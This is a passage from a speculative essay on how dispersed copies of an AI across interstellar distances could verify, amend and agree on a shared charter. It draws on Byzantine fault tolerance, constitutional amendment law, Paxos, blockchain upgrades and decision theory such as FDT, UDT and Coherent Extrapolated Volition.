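A broken copy usually gives everyone the same wrong answer, but a captured copy can send different answers to different neighbours. Computer scientists call this a *Byzantine* fault, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

With three copies, one liar can cause a split. Suppose copy A tells B that a vote passed and tells C that it failed. When B and C exchange reports, B cannot tell whether A lied to one of them or C is lying about what A said. C has the same problem with B. If each must follow A whenever A is honest, B has to adopt the amendment and C has to reject it.

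A fourth copy, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what they heard from A, and each follows the majority of the three accounts. If A is the liar, the other three are honest, so they all have the same three accounts and reach the same result. If C is the liar, B and D each have A's message and an honest report from the other, which outnumber C's false report.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 copies to withstand f liars among them when messages are unsigned. The standard procedure also needs f + 1 rounds of messages. For three liars, the group needs at least ten copies and four rounds. Those rounds would take up to 40 years in a cluster 10 light-years across and up to 8,000 years in the ball with a radius of 1,000 light-years.

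Digital signatures make lying harder. Each copy signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed. If A signs two contradictory results, B and C can prove it by showing each other the messages, and neither can invent a message from A. Honest copies can then agree on what a sender said no matter how many of the others lie. But they still need a majority to outvote f liars, which takes 2f + 1 copies in total. This holds only if messages arrive within a known time. If delays have no limit, the requirement goes back to 3f + 1 even with signatures, because nobody can tell a silent liar from an honest copy whose message is late.

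### When an amendment looks like damage

Knight and Leveson describe a system in which programs vote and the majority's result is "assumed to be the correct output". The vote shows only that one program differs from the rest. When a stored bit differs from its duplicates, it is nearly always an error, since they all started with the same value and nobody meant to change it. But people sometimes change a charter deliberately, so a copy that differs from the majority may not be wrong.

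Suppose nine sites form a cluster 10 light-years across, and the nearest of them is 1,000 light-years from the centre of the ball. The centre sends out a valid amendment in year 0. The nearest site receives it in year 1,000, and the farthest in about year 1,010. At first, only the nearest site has the new text, and the latest reports from its neighbours all show the old one. If the majority check restores whatever text most sites hold, it erases the amendment there. The same can then happen at each later site, because the earlier ones have gone back to the old text. The cluster can therefore lose a valid amendment even though every copy works as designed.

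A majority check is dangerous if attackers capture the majority. If a hostile group rewrites the charter at five of nine sites, the check treats the other four as damaged and rewrites them to match. The attackers then gain four sites they might never have been able to break into.

Stopping a disputed action when copies disagree would be safer than overwriting the minority. Knight and Leveson mention two systems that each ran a pair of programs and responded to disagreement this way. The Airbus A310's flap controls disconnected when the outputs differed by too much, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that an institution that cannot resolve a dilemma could choose an option that is worse than the best but clearly not catastrophic. A copy that is unsure whether to allow a launch can refuse it until the dispute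 is over.

Some disputes have no obvious safe default. If the copies disagree about whether simple digital minds can suffer, continuing to run those minds may be cruel, and deleting them may be worse. Pausing them might be safe, if the pause does them no harm and somebody is sure to restart them.

### Signed amendments

The charter could instead require every amendment to carry proof that it passed.

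1. The founding charter lists the public keys of everyone entitled to vote and the number of signatures an amendment needs.
2. Each amendment contains the voters' signatures and a *hash* of the text it changes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it is practically impossible to find a different text with the same code.
3. A copy that receives an amendment checks the signatures against the listed keys and the hash against its own charter.
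4. During a majority check, the copies compare their whole chains of amendments. A copy with a longer valid chain passes on what the others lack. A copy whose charter does not follow from its chain restores the text.

In the example above, the first site could show that its new text was lawful, and its neighbours would keep the amendment when it reached them. A damaged bit would change the hash, so the copies would still find and repair the damage. Attackers who rewrote five sites could not make the other four accept the new text without valid signatures.

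Signatures are only a partial remedy. They prove who approved an amendment, but attackers who capture enough voters can sign their own amendment and spread it with valid signatures. Two amendments that change the same text can also both collect enough signatures, unless the voting rule makes any two quorums overlap and no voter signs both. And since an expanding civilisation keeps adding voters, a distant site's list of valid keys is always out of date.

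Signature schemes might not last as long as the charter, because their security rests on mathematical assumptions that nobody has proved. If someone learned to forge signatures, the copies would need an amendment to adopt a new scheme, and they would have to authenticate that amendment with the broken scheme. The founders could reduce this risk by including keys for several unrelated schemes and requiring a valid signature under each.

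Nor can signatures settle what a clause means. For that the copies need one another's judgement, and so they have to wait for replies.

### What a cluster 10 light-years across can certify

Only nearby copies can reply quickly, and there may not be many. A ball 10 light-years across centred on the Sun contains only two star systems, the Sun and Alpha Centauri. A cluster of that size would have enough copies to vote only if it were in a denser part of the galaxy or had backup copies within each system. Suppose nine copies form such a cluster near the edge of the 1,000-light-year ball, and one of them concludes from a new experiment that simple digital minds can suffer.

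One copy sends the evidence to the other eight in year 0, and they all have it by year 10. Each copy assesses it and sends a signed verdict to the rest. By year 20, plus the time they spent assessing the evidence, every copy has all nine verdicts. If seven agree with the new interpretation, the cluster can certify that its charter is undamaged, that the amendments in it are validly signed, and that seven of nine copies accept the interpretation. It can also show that no copy signed different verdicts for different neighbours.

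The nine verdicts are worth less than nine independent opinions. Suppose each copy estimates how much weight a simple digital mind's suffering should have, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. By a standard result in statistics, the average of n such estimates is as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, nine copies are worth 1.8 independent estimates, and even a million copies would be worth no more than 2. A second cluster of nine whose errors were unrelated to the first would raise the total from 1.8 to 3.6.

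A cluster of nine neighbouring copies would have to be far away, because neighbours share the same surroundings. Radiation from a nearby supernova would cross the whole cluster within ten years. Neighbouring sites may also trade and exchange settlers, so a hostile group that controls the local economy could gain access to all nine copies. A copy on the far side of the settled region escapes most of these influences, but its reply takes almost 4,000 years.

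Copies 50 light-years away could reply within a century and might be far enough away to avoid some local hazards. That distance gives little protection against a persuasive but mistaken argument, or malicious software sent as a signal, since both travel as fast as the copies' own messages. Distance also doesn't remove flaws in the founding design.

The cluster also cannot confirm that its charter is up to date. Its latest news from the centre is about 1,000 years old, and its news from the opposite edge is nearly twice as old. If the centre lawfully repealed a clause 900 years ago, all nine copies would still enforce it, and a majority check would show no disagreement.

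## Constitutional amendment rules

Nine neighbouring copies can use a majority check to confirm that their charter is undamaged, but the check gives them no right to change it. That right must come from the charter's amendment rule, which determines who may propose a change, who votes, how many must agree, how long their votes stay valid, when the change takes effect and which clauses can never be changed. National constitutions offer many models, but nearly all of them assume that news crosses the country much faster than people change their minds.

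### Proposers, voters and thresholds

Under Article V of the United States Constitution, two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, or two thirds of the state legislatures can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Switzerland also lets citizens propose an amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months.

Proposals between stars would pile up if anyone could make them. Suppose the 1,000-light-year ball holds a million sites, and each sends out one proposal every 100,000 years, for a total of ten a year. A full poll from the edge takes 4,000 years, so up to 40,000 proposals could be open at once, many of them contradicting each other.

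A sponsorship rule would reduce the number of proposed amendments with little delay. At this density of sites, a copy well inside the settled sphere has about 125 neighbours within 50 light-years, and a copy at the edge has about half as many. Requiring signatures from 30 of them adds at most a century and stops a single copy whose values have drifted from putting its proposal to every other copy. The rule also favours regional concerns over problems noticed by a few widely scattered sites.

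Article V of the US Constitution requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. Switzerland requires a majority of those voting nationwide and a majority of the cantons. A charter could use a similar double count, by site and by inhabitant, so that neither many tiny outposts nor one crowded system could amend it alone. Both counts can travel in the same message, so the second adds no delay. Raising the threshold also adds little delay, as the polling times showed, so founders can set the threshold for security rather than speed.

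### A vote that lasted 202 years

Congress proposed what is now the Twenty-seventh Amendment on 25 September 1789, as one of twelve amendments. It delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Congress set no deadline for ratification. Seven states had ratified it by 1792, which was too few, and it was then almost forgotten. Ohio ratified it in 1873 in protest at a pay rise, and Wyoming followed in 1978.

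In 1982 Gregory Watson, an undergraduate at the University of Texas, wrote a paper arguing that the states could still ratify what became the Twenty-seventh Amendment. He got a C and began writing to state legislators. About thirty legislatures ratified it between 1983 and May 1992, enough to reach the required 38. The Archivist of the United States certified the amendment on 18 May, and both houses of Congress accepted it two days later with almost no opposition.

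The Supreme Court had earlier rejected the idea that a vote could stay open so long. In *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921), a man charged under the Prohibition laws argued that the Eighteenth Amendment was void because Congress had given the states only seven years to ratify it. The Court upheld the deadline, reasoning that proposal and ratification are steps in a single endeavour, so the ratifications should reflect the people's will in all regions "at relatively the same period". It also called the view that the unratified proposals of 1789 were still pending "quite untenable".

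In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), the Court instead left it to Congress to decide whether a state could ratify an amendment after rejecting it and whether a proposal had been pending too long. The case concerned an amendment on child labour that Congress had proposed in 1924. Kansas rejected it in 1925 and ratified it in 1937, and some of the state's legislators sued. When the pay amendment reached 38 states, the Justice Department advised that Article V contains no time limit and that the remark in *Dillon* was not binding. Congress's vote then ended most of the argument.

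The states eligible to vote on the Twenty-seventh Amendment changed greatly between its proposal in 1789 and its ratification in 1992. Eleven states belonged to the Union when Congress proposed it, so nine could have ratified it. By 1992 it needed 38, most of them from places that had not been states in 1789. Still, the amendment is a weaker precedent for counting very old votes than its dates suggest, because about thirty of the ratifications came within ten years and the old ones only added to that recent consensus.

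In an interstellar majority poll called from the centre, each copy votes when the proposal arrives. When the votes are counted, the nearest are almost 1,587 years old, and the farthest votes needed for a majority are 794 years old.

Old votes are especially dangerous if a site may turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse. Imagine a proposal that a tenth of the sites favour in any given century, with each site making up its mind afresh every time. If every yes counts forever, the share that has ever said yes after n centuries is

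1 − 0.9^n.

The share of sites that have ever voted for the proposal passes half after seven centuries and three quarters after fourteen. The proposal would then meet a three-quarters threshold even though no more than about a tenth of the sites had ever supported it at the same time, so the votes would not represent a single decision in any useful sense.

A right to withdraw ratification would help on Earth, though American practice goes against it. In 1868 Congress counted Ohio's and New Jersey's ratifications of the Fourteenth Amendment even though both states had withdrawn them. Canada's constitution lets a legislature revoke its assent until the amendment is proclaimed, and gives most amendments three years to gather support. Between stars, the right to withdraw would mostly benefit sites near the centre. In the majority poll from the centre, a site r light-years away votes in year r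 and must send any withdrawal by year 1,587 − r for it to arrive before the count. A site 100 light-years away therefore has 1,387 years to reconsider, while one 794 light-years away has none.

Letting votes expire is fairer, but if they expire in less than 794 years, the centre can never hold a valid majority.

A common voting date is a better remedy. The centre sends the proposal in year 0, every site has it by year 1,000, and all vote that year. A majority of the votes reaches the centre by about year 1,794, only about two centuries later than if each site had voted on arrival. A unanimous vote takes 2,000 years either way. This comes close to what the Court wanted in *Dillon*, because the voters would act in the same year, although each would know the others only as they were centuries earlier.

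### When a site says nothing

Amendment rules on Earth treat silence as refusal, abstention, or assent. Under Article V of the US Constitution, a state that does nothing in effect refuses. An Irish constitutional referendum counts only the votes cast, so silence is an abstention. The 1974 treaty on the safety of life at sea treats silence as assent. Most of its technical amendments take effect after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the member governments, or from governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. States adopted this rule because waiting for explicit acceptances had kept earlier amendments from taking effect for years.

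In this invented example, 1,000 sites receive a proposal, 400 approve, 250 refuse and 350 do not answer.

| Silence counts as | Support | Correct if the silent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Assent | 75% | approve, and their replies are late or lost |
| Refusal | 40% | are opposed |
| Abstention | 62% | no longer exist |

The site counting replies cannot tell why a copy has not replied, just as it cannot tell why a log is missing. Waiting helps only if the reply is late, and silence can count as assent only after the longest possible round trip has passed.

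How silence is counted also affects whether contradictory amendments can both pass. Suppose that, out of 1,000 sites, two groups of 300 lose contact with everyone else, and each unanimously approves an amendment that contradicts the other's. If silence is assent, each group counts 1,000 votes in favour. If silence is abstention, each counts 300 in favour and none against. Both amendments pass in either case. If silence is refusal, neither passes, because each has only 300 of the 1,000 votes. Of the three rules, only counting silence as refusal guarantees that any two majorities share a member.

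Counting votes against the original roll makes the charter harder to amend as sites die. If one site in a thousand dies each century and none are replaced, more than a quarter of the roll is gone after about 29,000 years, and even unanimous survivors cannot meet a three-quarters threshold. Richard Albert, a scholar of constitutional change, uses the term *constructive unamendability* for a clause that the rules allow people to change but political conditions prevent them from changing. The loss of sites could similarly make a whole charter unamendable in practice.

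The copies should therefore remove dead sites from the roll while they still have enough votes, and treat each removal as an amendment that needs approval under the existing roll. Automatic removal after a long silence would be simpler, but if a war or a jammed relay cut the settled region in two, each half would remove the other and go on amending alone.

### Two amendments that cross on the way

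Suppose a site at the eastern edge proposes to forbid painless killing, and in the same year a site at the western edge proposes to guarantee every colony the right to permit it. Each proposal gathers signatures as it spreads. If copies may sign only the first proposal that reaches them, each gets half the sites and neither gets a majority. If the eastern proposal leaves a century earlier, it reaches about 55 per cent of the sites first and passes. That head start, though tiny compared with the length of the vote, would decide the result even if most copies preferred the western proposal.

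Amendment rules cannot simply favor the earlier of two competing proposals, because "earlier" has no absolute meaning here. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines one event as happening before another only if the first could have influenced the second. This holds when both events occur in the same place in that order, when the first sends a message that the second receives, or when a chain of such steps connects them. Otherwise the events are *concurrent*, and neither comes before the other. Lamport noted the resemblance to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about the order of two events that are too far apart for light to connect.

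Lamport also showed how to impose an order by convention. Each machine keeps a counter and attaches its value to every message. A machine that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. Sorting events by counter and breaking ties by a fixed ranking of the machines gives a single list in which no cause follows its effect, though the order of concurrent events is arbitrary. If the charter names a frame of reference, the copies already have a common calendar and can sort by date instead.

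Several rules could choose between the two proposals, and each invites a different abuse.

| Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The earlier date in the charter's frame wins | Rewards haste |
| The proposal with more signatures wins | Late ballots can reverse the result until the last one is in |
| The text with the lower hash wins | An author can reword a proposal until it gets a low hash |
| The proposal from the higher-ranked site wins | Gives some sites a lasting privilege |
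| Neither passes | Any site can block a proposal by sending out its opposite |

The hash rule is easy to cheat, though it looks impartial. An author who tries 1,000 harmless wordings beats a rival who tries only one about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Every recipient can detect a backdated proposal because it arrives late. A proposal sent from 1,500 light-years away should arrive 1,500 years after its date, so if its author backdates it by 500 years, it arrives 500 years late. Copies could reject late arrivals, but a hostile author might then send the proposal on time to some sites and late to others, so that the copies disagree about whether it counts.

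Sorting proposals by date also requires waiting. A site that receives the eastern proposal can't rule out an earlier rival until a signal from the farthest site would have had time to arrive. The centre can do so in year 1,000, and sites at the edge in year 2,000. If every site waits until it can rule out earlier rivals before signing, all of them will know which proposal has priority, though they can still vote it down.

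Lamport's later paper *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998) offers a way to break a deadlock without relying on dates. It describes an imaginary legislature on the Greek island of Paxos whose members keep wandering out of the chamber. The procedure has two steps when adapted to the copies.

1. A coordinator opens a numbered round and asks a majority of copies to promise to ignore lower-numbered rounds. Each replies with the amendment it accepted most recently, if any, and the number of that round.
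2. The coordinator must put forward the amendment accepted in the highest-numbered round reported. If no copy reports one, it may choose freely. The amendment passes if a majority accepts it.

Once a majority has accepted an amendment, every later majority includes at least one copy that accepted it, so a later round cannot overturn it by accident. This guarantee depends on honest copies and a fixed membership roll. Two round trips between the centre and a majority of copies take about 3,175 years. Rival coordinators can keep interrupting each other with higher-numbered rounds and never finish. Naming a single coordinator in the charter would prevent this, but would let that site choose which proposals come up when no copy has yet accepted one.

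### Choosing a date for the change

Notice of an amendment takes negligible time to spread on Earth, and constitutions often add a delay on purpose. The Eighteenth Amendment took effect one year after ratification so that brewers and distillers could wind up their businesses. In *Dillon*, the Court had to decide when that year began. The thirty-sixth state ratified the amendment on 16 January 1919, but the Secretary of State did not proclaim the result until 29 January. Dillon, who allegedly committed his offence on 17 January 1920, argued that the law was not yet in force. The Court held that the year ran from the thirty-sixth state's ratification, not from the proclamation.

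The Court's rule would be absurd if applied between stars. A majority poll run from the centre ends in year 1,587, and a site at the edge would then be breaking a law it could not hear of for another thousand years. The charter has to either set a common date for an amendment to take effect everywhere or let each site adopt it when the news arrives.

For all sites to adopt an amendment on the same date, they must wait until about year 2,587. By then the deciding votes are between 1,794 and 2,587 years old, and about 1,990 on average, so the sites can switch together only to a rule based on very old information. A cancellation sent after the announcement reaches the sites at the edge after the new rule has taken effect there, so allowing a century to reconsider means moving the date to year 2,687.

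If each site adopts the amendment when it arrives, the centre changes in year 1,587 and the edge in year 2,587. For the thousand years between, the old and new rules are both in force, separated by a boundary that moves outward at the speed of light. A ban on painless killing protects the residents of each colony, so making colonies near the centre wait for those at the edge gains nothing. But sites that adopted a limit on probe speed first would lose territory to sites that had not heard of it. So a common date may make sense for amendments about competition between sites, but usually not for those about how colonies treat their own inhabitants.

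Two parties in different star systems could agree that the charter in force at one named site on the day of signing will govern their contract, regardless of later changes.

### Clauses that nobody may change

Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect human dignity, the democratic order or the division of the country into states. Yaniv Roznai found in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) that fewer than a fifth of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 had an unamendable clause of this kind, compared with more than half of those adopted between 1989 and 2013.

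Roznai justifies limits on amendment by distinguishing the people's original power to make a constitution from the delegated power to amend it. The bodies that amend it act as trustees, so they may not destroy what the people entrusted to them. On this view, some limits exist even if they are unwritten. India's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), when it held, seven to six, that parliament may amend the constitution but not alter its basic structure.

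Albert, in *Constitutional Amendments* (2019), is more sceptical of permanent limits. He distinguishes an amendment, which corrects or elaborates a constitution, from a *dismemberment*, which transforms its rights, structure or identity. He would allow dismemberment, but only through the procedure used to found the constitution, so that it is as hard as the founding was. The copies could not easily follow this advice, because their founders could meet in one solar system but the whole electorate no longer can.

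Unamendable clauses can protect bad values as well as good ones. In March 1861 Congress proposed an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot, but like the pay amendment, it had no ratification deadline.

Clauses that forbid amendment often do not protect themselves, so a majority can repeal such a clause first and then change whatever it protected. Portugal's 1976 constitution listed collective ownership of the main means of production among its untouchable principles, and a 1989 revision removed it from the list. To prevent this, a charter would have to make the prohibition itself unamendable.

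In India, one court can decide for the whole country whether an amendment breaches the constitution's unamendable core, but copies spread across the stars would each have to judge for themselves. If half accepted an amendment as lawful and the rest rejected it, the copies would split. The founders could avoid disputed judgements by protecting only exact words, which copies can compare mechanically. But an amendment could then redefine "mind" to exclude simple digital minds while leaving the wording of the ban on suffering unchanged. Protecting the definitions as well would prevent this, but it would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

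### A rule that changes itself

The amendment rule is part of the charter, so the copies may want to change it too. In *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that using the rule to change itself is logically odd. Suppose three quarters of the sites can amend the charter, and only they can. Three quarters then vote that half is enough from now on. The new rule takes its validity from the old one but also contradicts it, and a valid argument from a consistent premise cannot have a conclusion that contradicts that premise.

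Ross's solution was an unwritten rule above the charter, requiring people to obey the authority that the constitution sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. The unwritten rule never changes, so no rule has to amend itself. Peter Suber, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), thinks the difficulty comes from demanding logical derivation. Legal systems have long used their amendment rules to change those same rules, and he argues that acceptance by the people who live under them can make such changes valid.

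A simpler reply, which works well within one country, is that the two rules never apply at the same time, because the old one is valid until the change and the new one afterwards. But sites 1,000 light-years apart do not change over at the same moment unless the charter sets a common date. Suppose the centre announces in year 1,817 that the threshold has dropped from three quarters to half, and each site adopts the change when the news arrives. In year 2,000 a site at the edge, which has not yet heard, calls a vote on painless killing, and 60 per cent of the sites approve. The proposal fails under the three-quarters threshold known to the proposer but passes under the lower threshold in force at the centre when the ballot arrived there.

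The charter can prevent this by tying each vote to the text the proposal would change. A signed proposal already carries a hash of that text, so every site can see which threshold applies. The vote on painless killing then fails everywhere, and its supporters have to start again under the new rule. This delays them by up to 4,000 years, but the sites do not end up with two charters.

Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is a move. It first appeared in Douglas Hofstadter's *Scientific American* column in 1982. Players begin with some immutable rules and some mutable ones, and take turns proposing changes. Immutable rules override mutable ones. A unanimous vote can make an immutable rule mutable, and players can then amend it like any other mutable rule. At first every change needs a unanimous vote, but after two rounds the requirement drops to a simple majority unless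 the players have decided otherwise. No change may apply retroactively. If two rules of the same kind conflict, the one with the lower number wins.

These provisions deal with several of the problems above, but Nomic also relies on the players following one conversation. One player acts as judge and settles disputes about what the rules currently are. Agora, a Nomic played over the internet since 1993, still needs a special procedure for disputed records, under which certain official reports become binding after a week if nobody challenges them, even if they contain errors. For copies at opposite edges of the ball, the challenge period would have to exceed 4,000 years.

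### Revising a universal code

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, lists its Space Governance Plan under "Speculative Analysis" on its contents page. According to Forethought, the plan's "Mitigating downside risks" section discusses how people might choose and revise a universal code, and who should vote on it. The plan considers markets and democratic procedures for deciding which acts are harmful enough to prevent everywhere. Forethought adds that none of these procedures could work without a way to enforce decisions across the universe.

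If sites bid in a market to have an act forbidden or allowed, a price that reflects every site's bid would take as long to form as a full poll, because bids travel no faster than ballots. Bidding would show how strongly each site cares, which a simple vote does not, but it would also give rich colonies more influence and give no influence to the minds they mistreat.

The delays are also a practical reason for people to reflect on the rules before the probes leave, as Forethought suggests. A message to Neptune and back takes about eight hours, and a full poll from the edge of the ball takes roughly four million times as long.

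The code could also be stricter about some duties than others. Forethought would tolerate a few people avoiding their galactic taxes, but no gap in the watch for experiments that might destroy the universe. An amendment rule could follow the same scale. A majority could change the tax rate, while weakening the watch might need approval from nearly every site.

### Amendments to ledgers without a centre

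Some blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many independent computers, let their participants change the rules without a central authority. In Bitcoin, the operators who add blocks of transactions to the ledger can mark those blocks to signal readiness for a new rule. An upgrade called SegWit at first needed the signal in 95 per cent of blocks over a period of about two weeks, with a deadline a year after signalling began. Support stayed well below that for months. Some users then threatened to reject, from 1 August 2017, any block without the signal, and the operators adopted a quicker scheme with a threshold of 80 per cent. SegWit took effect that August, after opponents of Bitcoin's direction had split off to form Bitcoin Cash.

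For the Taproot upgrade in 2021, the threshold was 90 per cent and the window about three months. Operators reached the threshold in June, and the rule took effect in November, which gave everyone time to install the software. The signals measured readiness more than opinion, since a new rule is dangerous if many computers do not enforce it. Copies at different stars would want the same assurance, but each site's report that it was ready would take centuries to reach distant sites.

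Tezos, another blockchain, builds its whole amendment procedure into its software. Participants with enough of its currency propose new versions and vote in two rounds, with a pause between them for testing. To pass, a version needs a minimum turnout, and 80 per cent of the yes and no votes must be in favour. The computers on the network then switch to it automatically. The required turnout follows the turnout in earlier votes, within fixed limits, so falling participation does not block every change. The same rule would stop dead sites from blocking amendments to an AI's values, but it would also let two regions out of contact pass contradictory ones, because each would treat the other's silence as abstention.

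In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's code kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for about four weeks, so Ethereum's developers and users had that long to decide whether to rewrite the ledger and return the money. They had no formal amendment rule. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent of the votes favoured the change, but the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July. A minority refused because they thought nobody should be able to reverse a valid transaction, and they split off to continue the old ledger as Ethereum Classic.

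Faster messages would not have prevented the Ethereum split, because both sides had heard all the arguments within seconds of each other. Anyone who held ether before the split owned it on both ledgers afterward. A star system cannot keep two rival charters in the same way, because its copy of the AI has to choose one to enforce.

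## Rules agreed in advance and applied by each copy alone

The founders could avoid the long wait for a vote by giving every copy the same rule for changing the charter, which each copy would apply alone. They would hope that copies applying the rule to the same facts would all make the same change without exchanging messages. A delegate with discretion also acts alone, but nobody can be sure what it will decide.

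The rule could take three forms. A *trigger clause* specifies an observation and the change that follows from it. In a *common procedure*, every copy applies the same fixed method of reasoning to the same inputs and adopts the answer. In a *predicted vote*, each copy works out what the quorum would decide if it could vote, and acts on that.

### One amendment in three forms

Suppose the charter lists the kinds of mind that a copy must protect from suffering, and the amendment would add simple digital minds to the list.

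Under a trigger clause, the founders describe an experiment before the probes leave and instruct every copy to run it in year 5,000. A copy that gets a positive result adds simple digital minds to its list. All the sites change in the same year, however far apart they are. But the founders have to know in advance which question will matter and what result would settle it. And if a million sites run the experiment and it gives a false positive once in 1,000 times, about 1,000 will amend their charters by mistake. Repeating the experiment would not catch errors common to every run, such as those caused by a badly built instrument.

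A shared procedure suits founders who cannot say what would settle the question but can agree on how to think about it. Every copy holds the same archive of studies and arguments. In year 5,000, each copy loads a reasoning program exactly as the founders left it, gives the program the archive and runs it for a fixed number of steps. The program scores the case for protecting simple digital minds from 0 to 1, and the copy amends its charter if the score is above 0.5. If the archives are identical and the machines make no errors, every copy will get exactly the same score.

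In a predicted vote, each copy estimates how the others would vote and acts on the result, so it needs no test or archive. For example, a copy at the edge of the ball, 1,000 light-years from the center, uses the latest news to model every other site, estimates that 62 per cent would approve, and amends its charter at once. However, its news from the opposite edge is 2,000 years old, and the copy there is making its own prediction from different old reports, so the two may reach different results.

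### Why copies might agree without talking

Much of the theory starts from the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a version he sent to twenty friends. Each friend chose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each player would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

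Hofstadter hoped his friends would all cooperate. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone also settles what to do in the game, all good reasoners must reach the same answer. They will then all cooperate or all defect, and each earns more if they all cooperate. He called people *superrational* if they reason this way and rely on one another to do the same. But fourteen of his friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

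The argument fits copies that run the same program better than it fits twenty friends. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine an agent who plays against a perfect psychological twin in another room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000. Under their theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best result. The twin computes the same function, so the agent cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such pairs to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum even if their designs differ.

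The decisions of two copies from the same factory are linked in this way only while the copies go on reasoning alike, because a common origin is not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the twin with an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Someone with the lesion gains nothing by giving up cigarettes, because the lesion does not depend on anyone's reasoning about whether to smoke.

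If two agents are imperfectly alike, their choices are still linked, but more weakly. How alike they must be for cooperation to make sense depends on the payoffs. If the twin makes the same choice with probability r, cooperating yields 1,000,000r on average and defecting yields 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r), so cooperating is better when r is above about 0.5005. With Hofstadter's payoffs, r would have to exceed 5/7, or about 0.71. Copies could therefore drift a good deal and still have reason to cooperate, though they would need to be far more alike than that to arrive at identical charters.

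Updateless decision theory is a related theory about keeping to a plan. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a page on the rationality forum LessWrong, credits it to Wei Dai, who first described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent follows the policy, or complete plan of what to do after each possible observation, that looked best by its prior beliefs. In one example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. It asks the agent for $100 on heads, and on tails it pays $10,000 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100, or $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

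A trigger clause can put a copy in the same position. Suppose the clause requires any copy that finds native life to give up half its star system to protect that life. Every copy might welcome this at launch, since the loss will probably fall on another copy. A copy that does find life may later want to be excused, but an updateless one would still comply.

Philosophers disagree about whether such choices are rational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, discusses a game with two transparent boxes in which a predictor rewards people it expects to take only one. The essay defends taking both because that guarantees an extra $1,000, but grants that people who take one mostly end up far richer. Another essay, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, treats the puzzles as a matter of cooperating with one's past self, outside decision theory proper. Founders could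 try to build copies that honour a commitment without first settling which theory of rationality is right.

These theories mainly explain why a copy would keep to a shared rule when it could gain by breaking it. Copies with the same goals seldom face that temptation. They have more trouble choosing the same text, and reasoning alike can even make it harder to coordinate. Suppose an amendment works only if one of two neighbouring copies runs a dangerous experiment while the other stays clear as a reserve. If each considers only its own action and they reason identically, either both run the experiment or both stay clear. They would do better to choose a whole plan that assigns the experiment to copy 1 and the reserve to copy 2, with each copy using its number to find its role. The founders should therefore write a rule that assigns an action to every site.

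### A procedure for finding values

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a procedure that could find new values as well as apply old ones. An AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agree. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would not give him what he wants. A charter could adopt this as the common procedure, and each copy would then work out whether people under those conditions would want simple digital minds protected.

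Yudkowsky describes three things that make an extrapolation less reliable: *spread* (unpredictability), *muddle* (self-contradiction) and *distance* (the difficulty of explaining the result to people as they are now). He imagines Fred, who has never heard of AI, studying for years until he could write one. Versions of Fred whose histories had diverged by chance would probably write different AIs. Two copies that extrapolate separately could disagree for the same reason, even if neither made a mistake. They could avoid this by using the same random numbers wherever chance plays a part, but the answer might then depend on which numbers the founders happened to supply.

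When there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down. A copy at the edge would wait 2,000 years for a programmer at the centre to answer, and shutting down would leave its colony without a guardian. Another of his precautions is easier to use between stars. He would require much less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. A charter could similarly let a copy rely on an extrapolation to stop people from deleting simple digital minds, but not to order them to create more.

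The procedure can also give a different result from a vote. Yudkowsky counts the strength of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent might offset a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. If most sites mildly favoured an amendment to protect simple digital minds and a few strongly objected, a predicted vote would pass it but an extrapolation might not.

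### Three premises

The argument that copies can agree without messages has three premises:

1. The copies run the same procedure.
2. They have the same relevant inputs.
3. The procedure gives stable answers.

It also assumes that any hardware can repeat a computation exactly, at any date, and that nobody can forge the signatures that identify the founders' program and archive.

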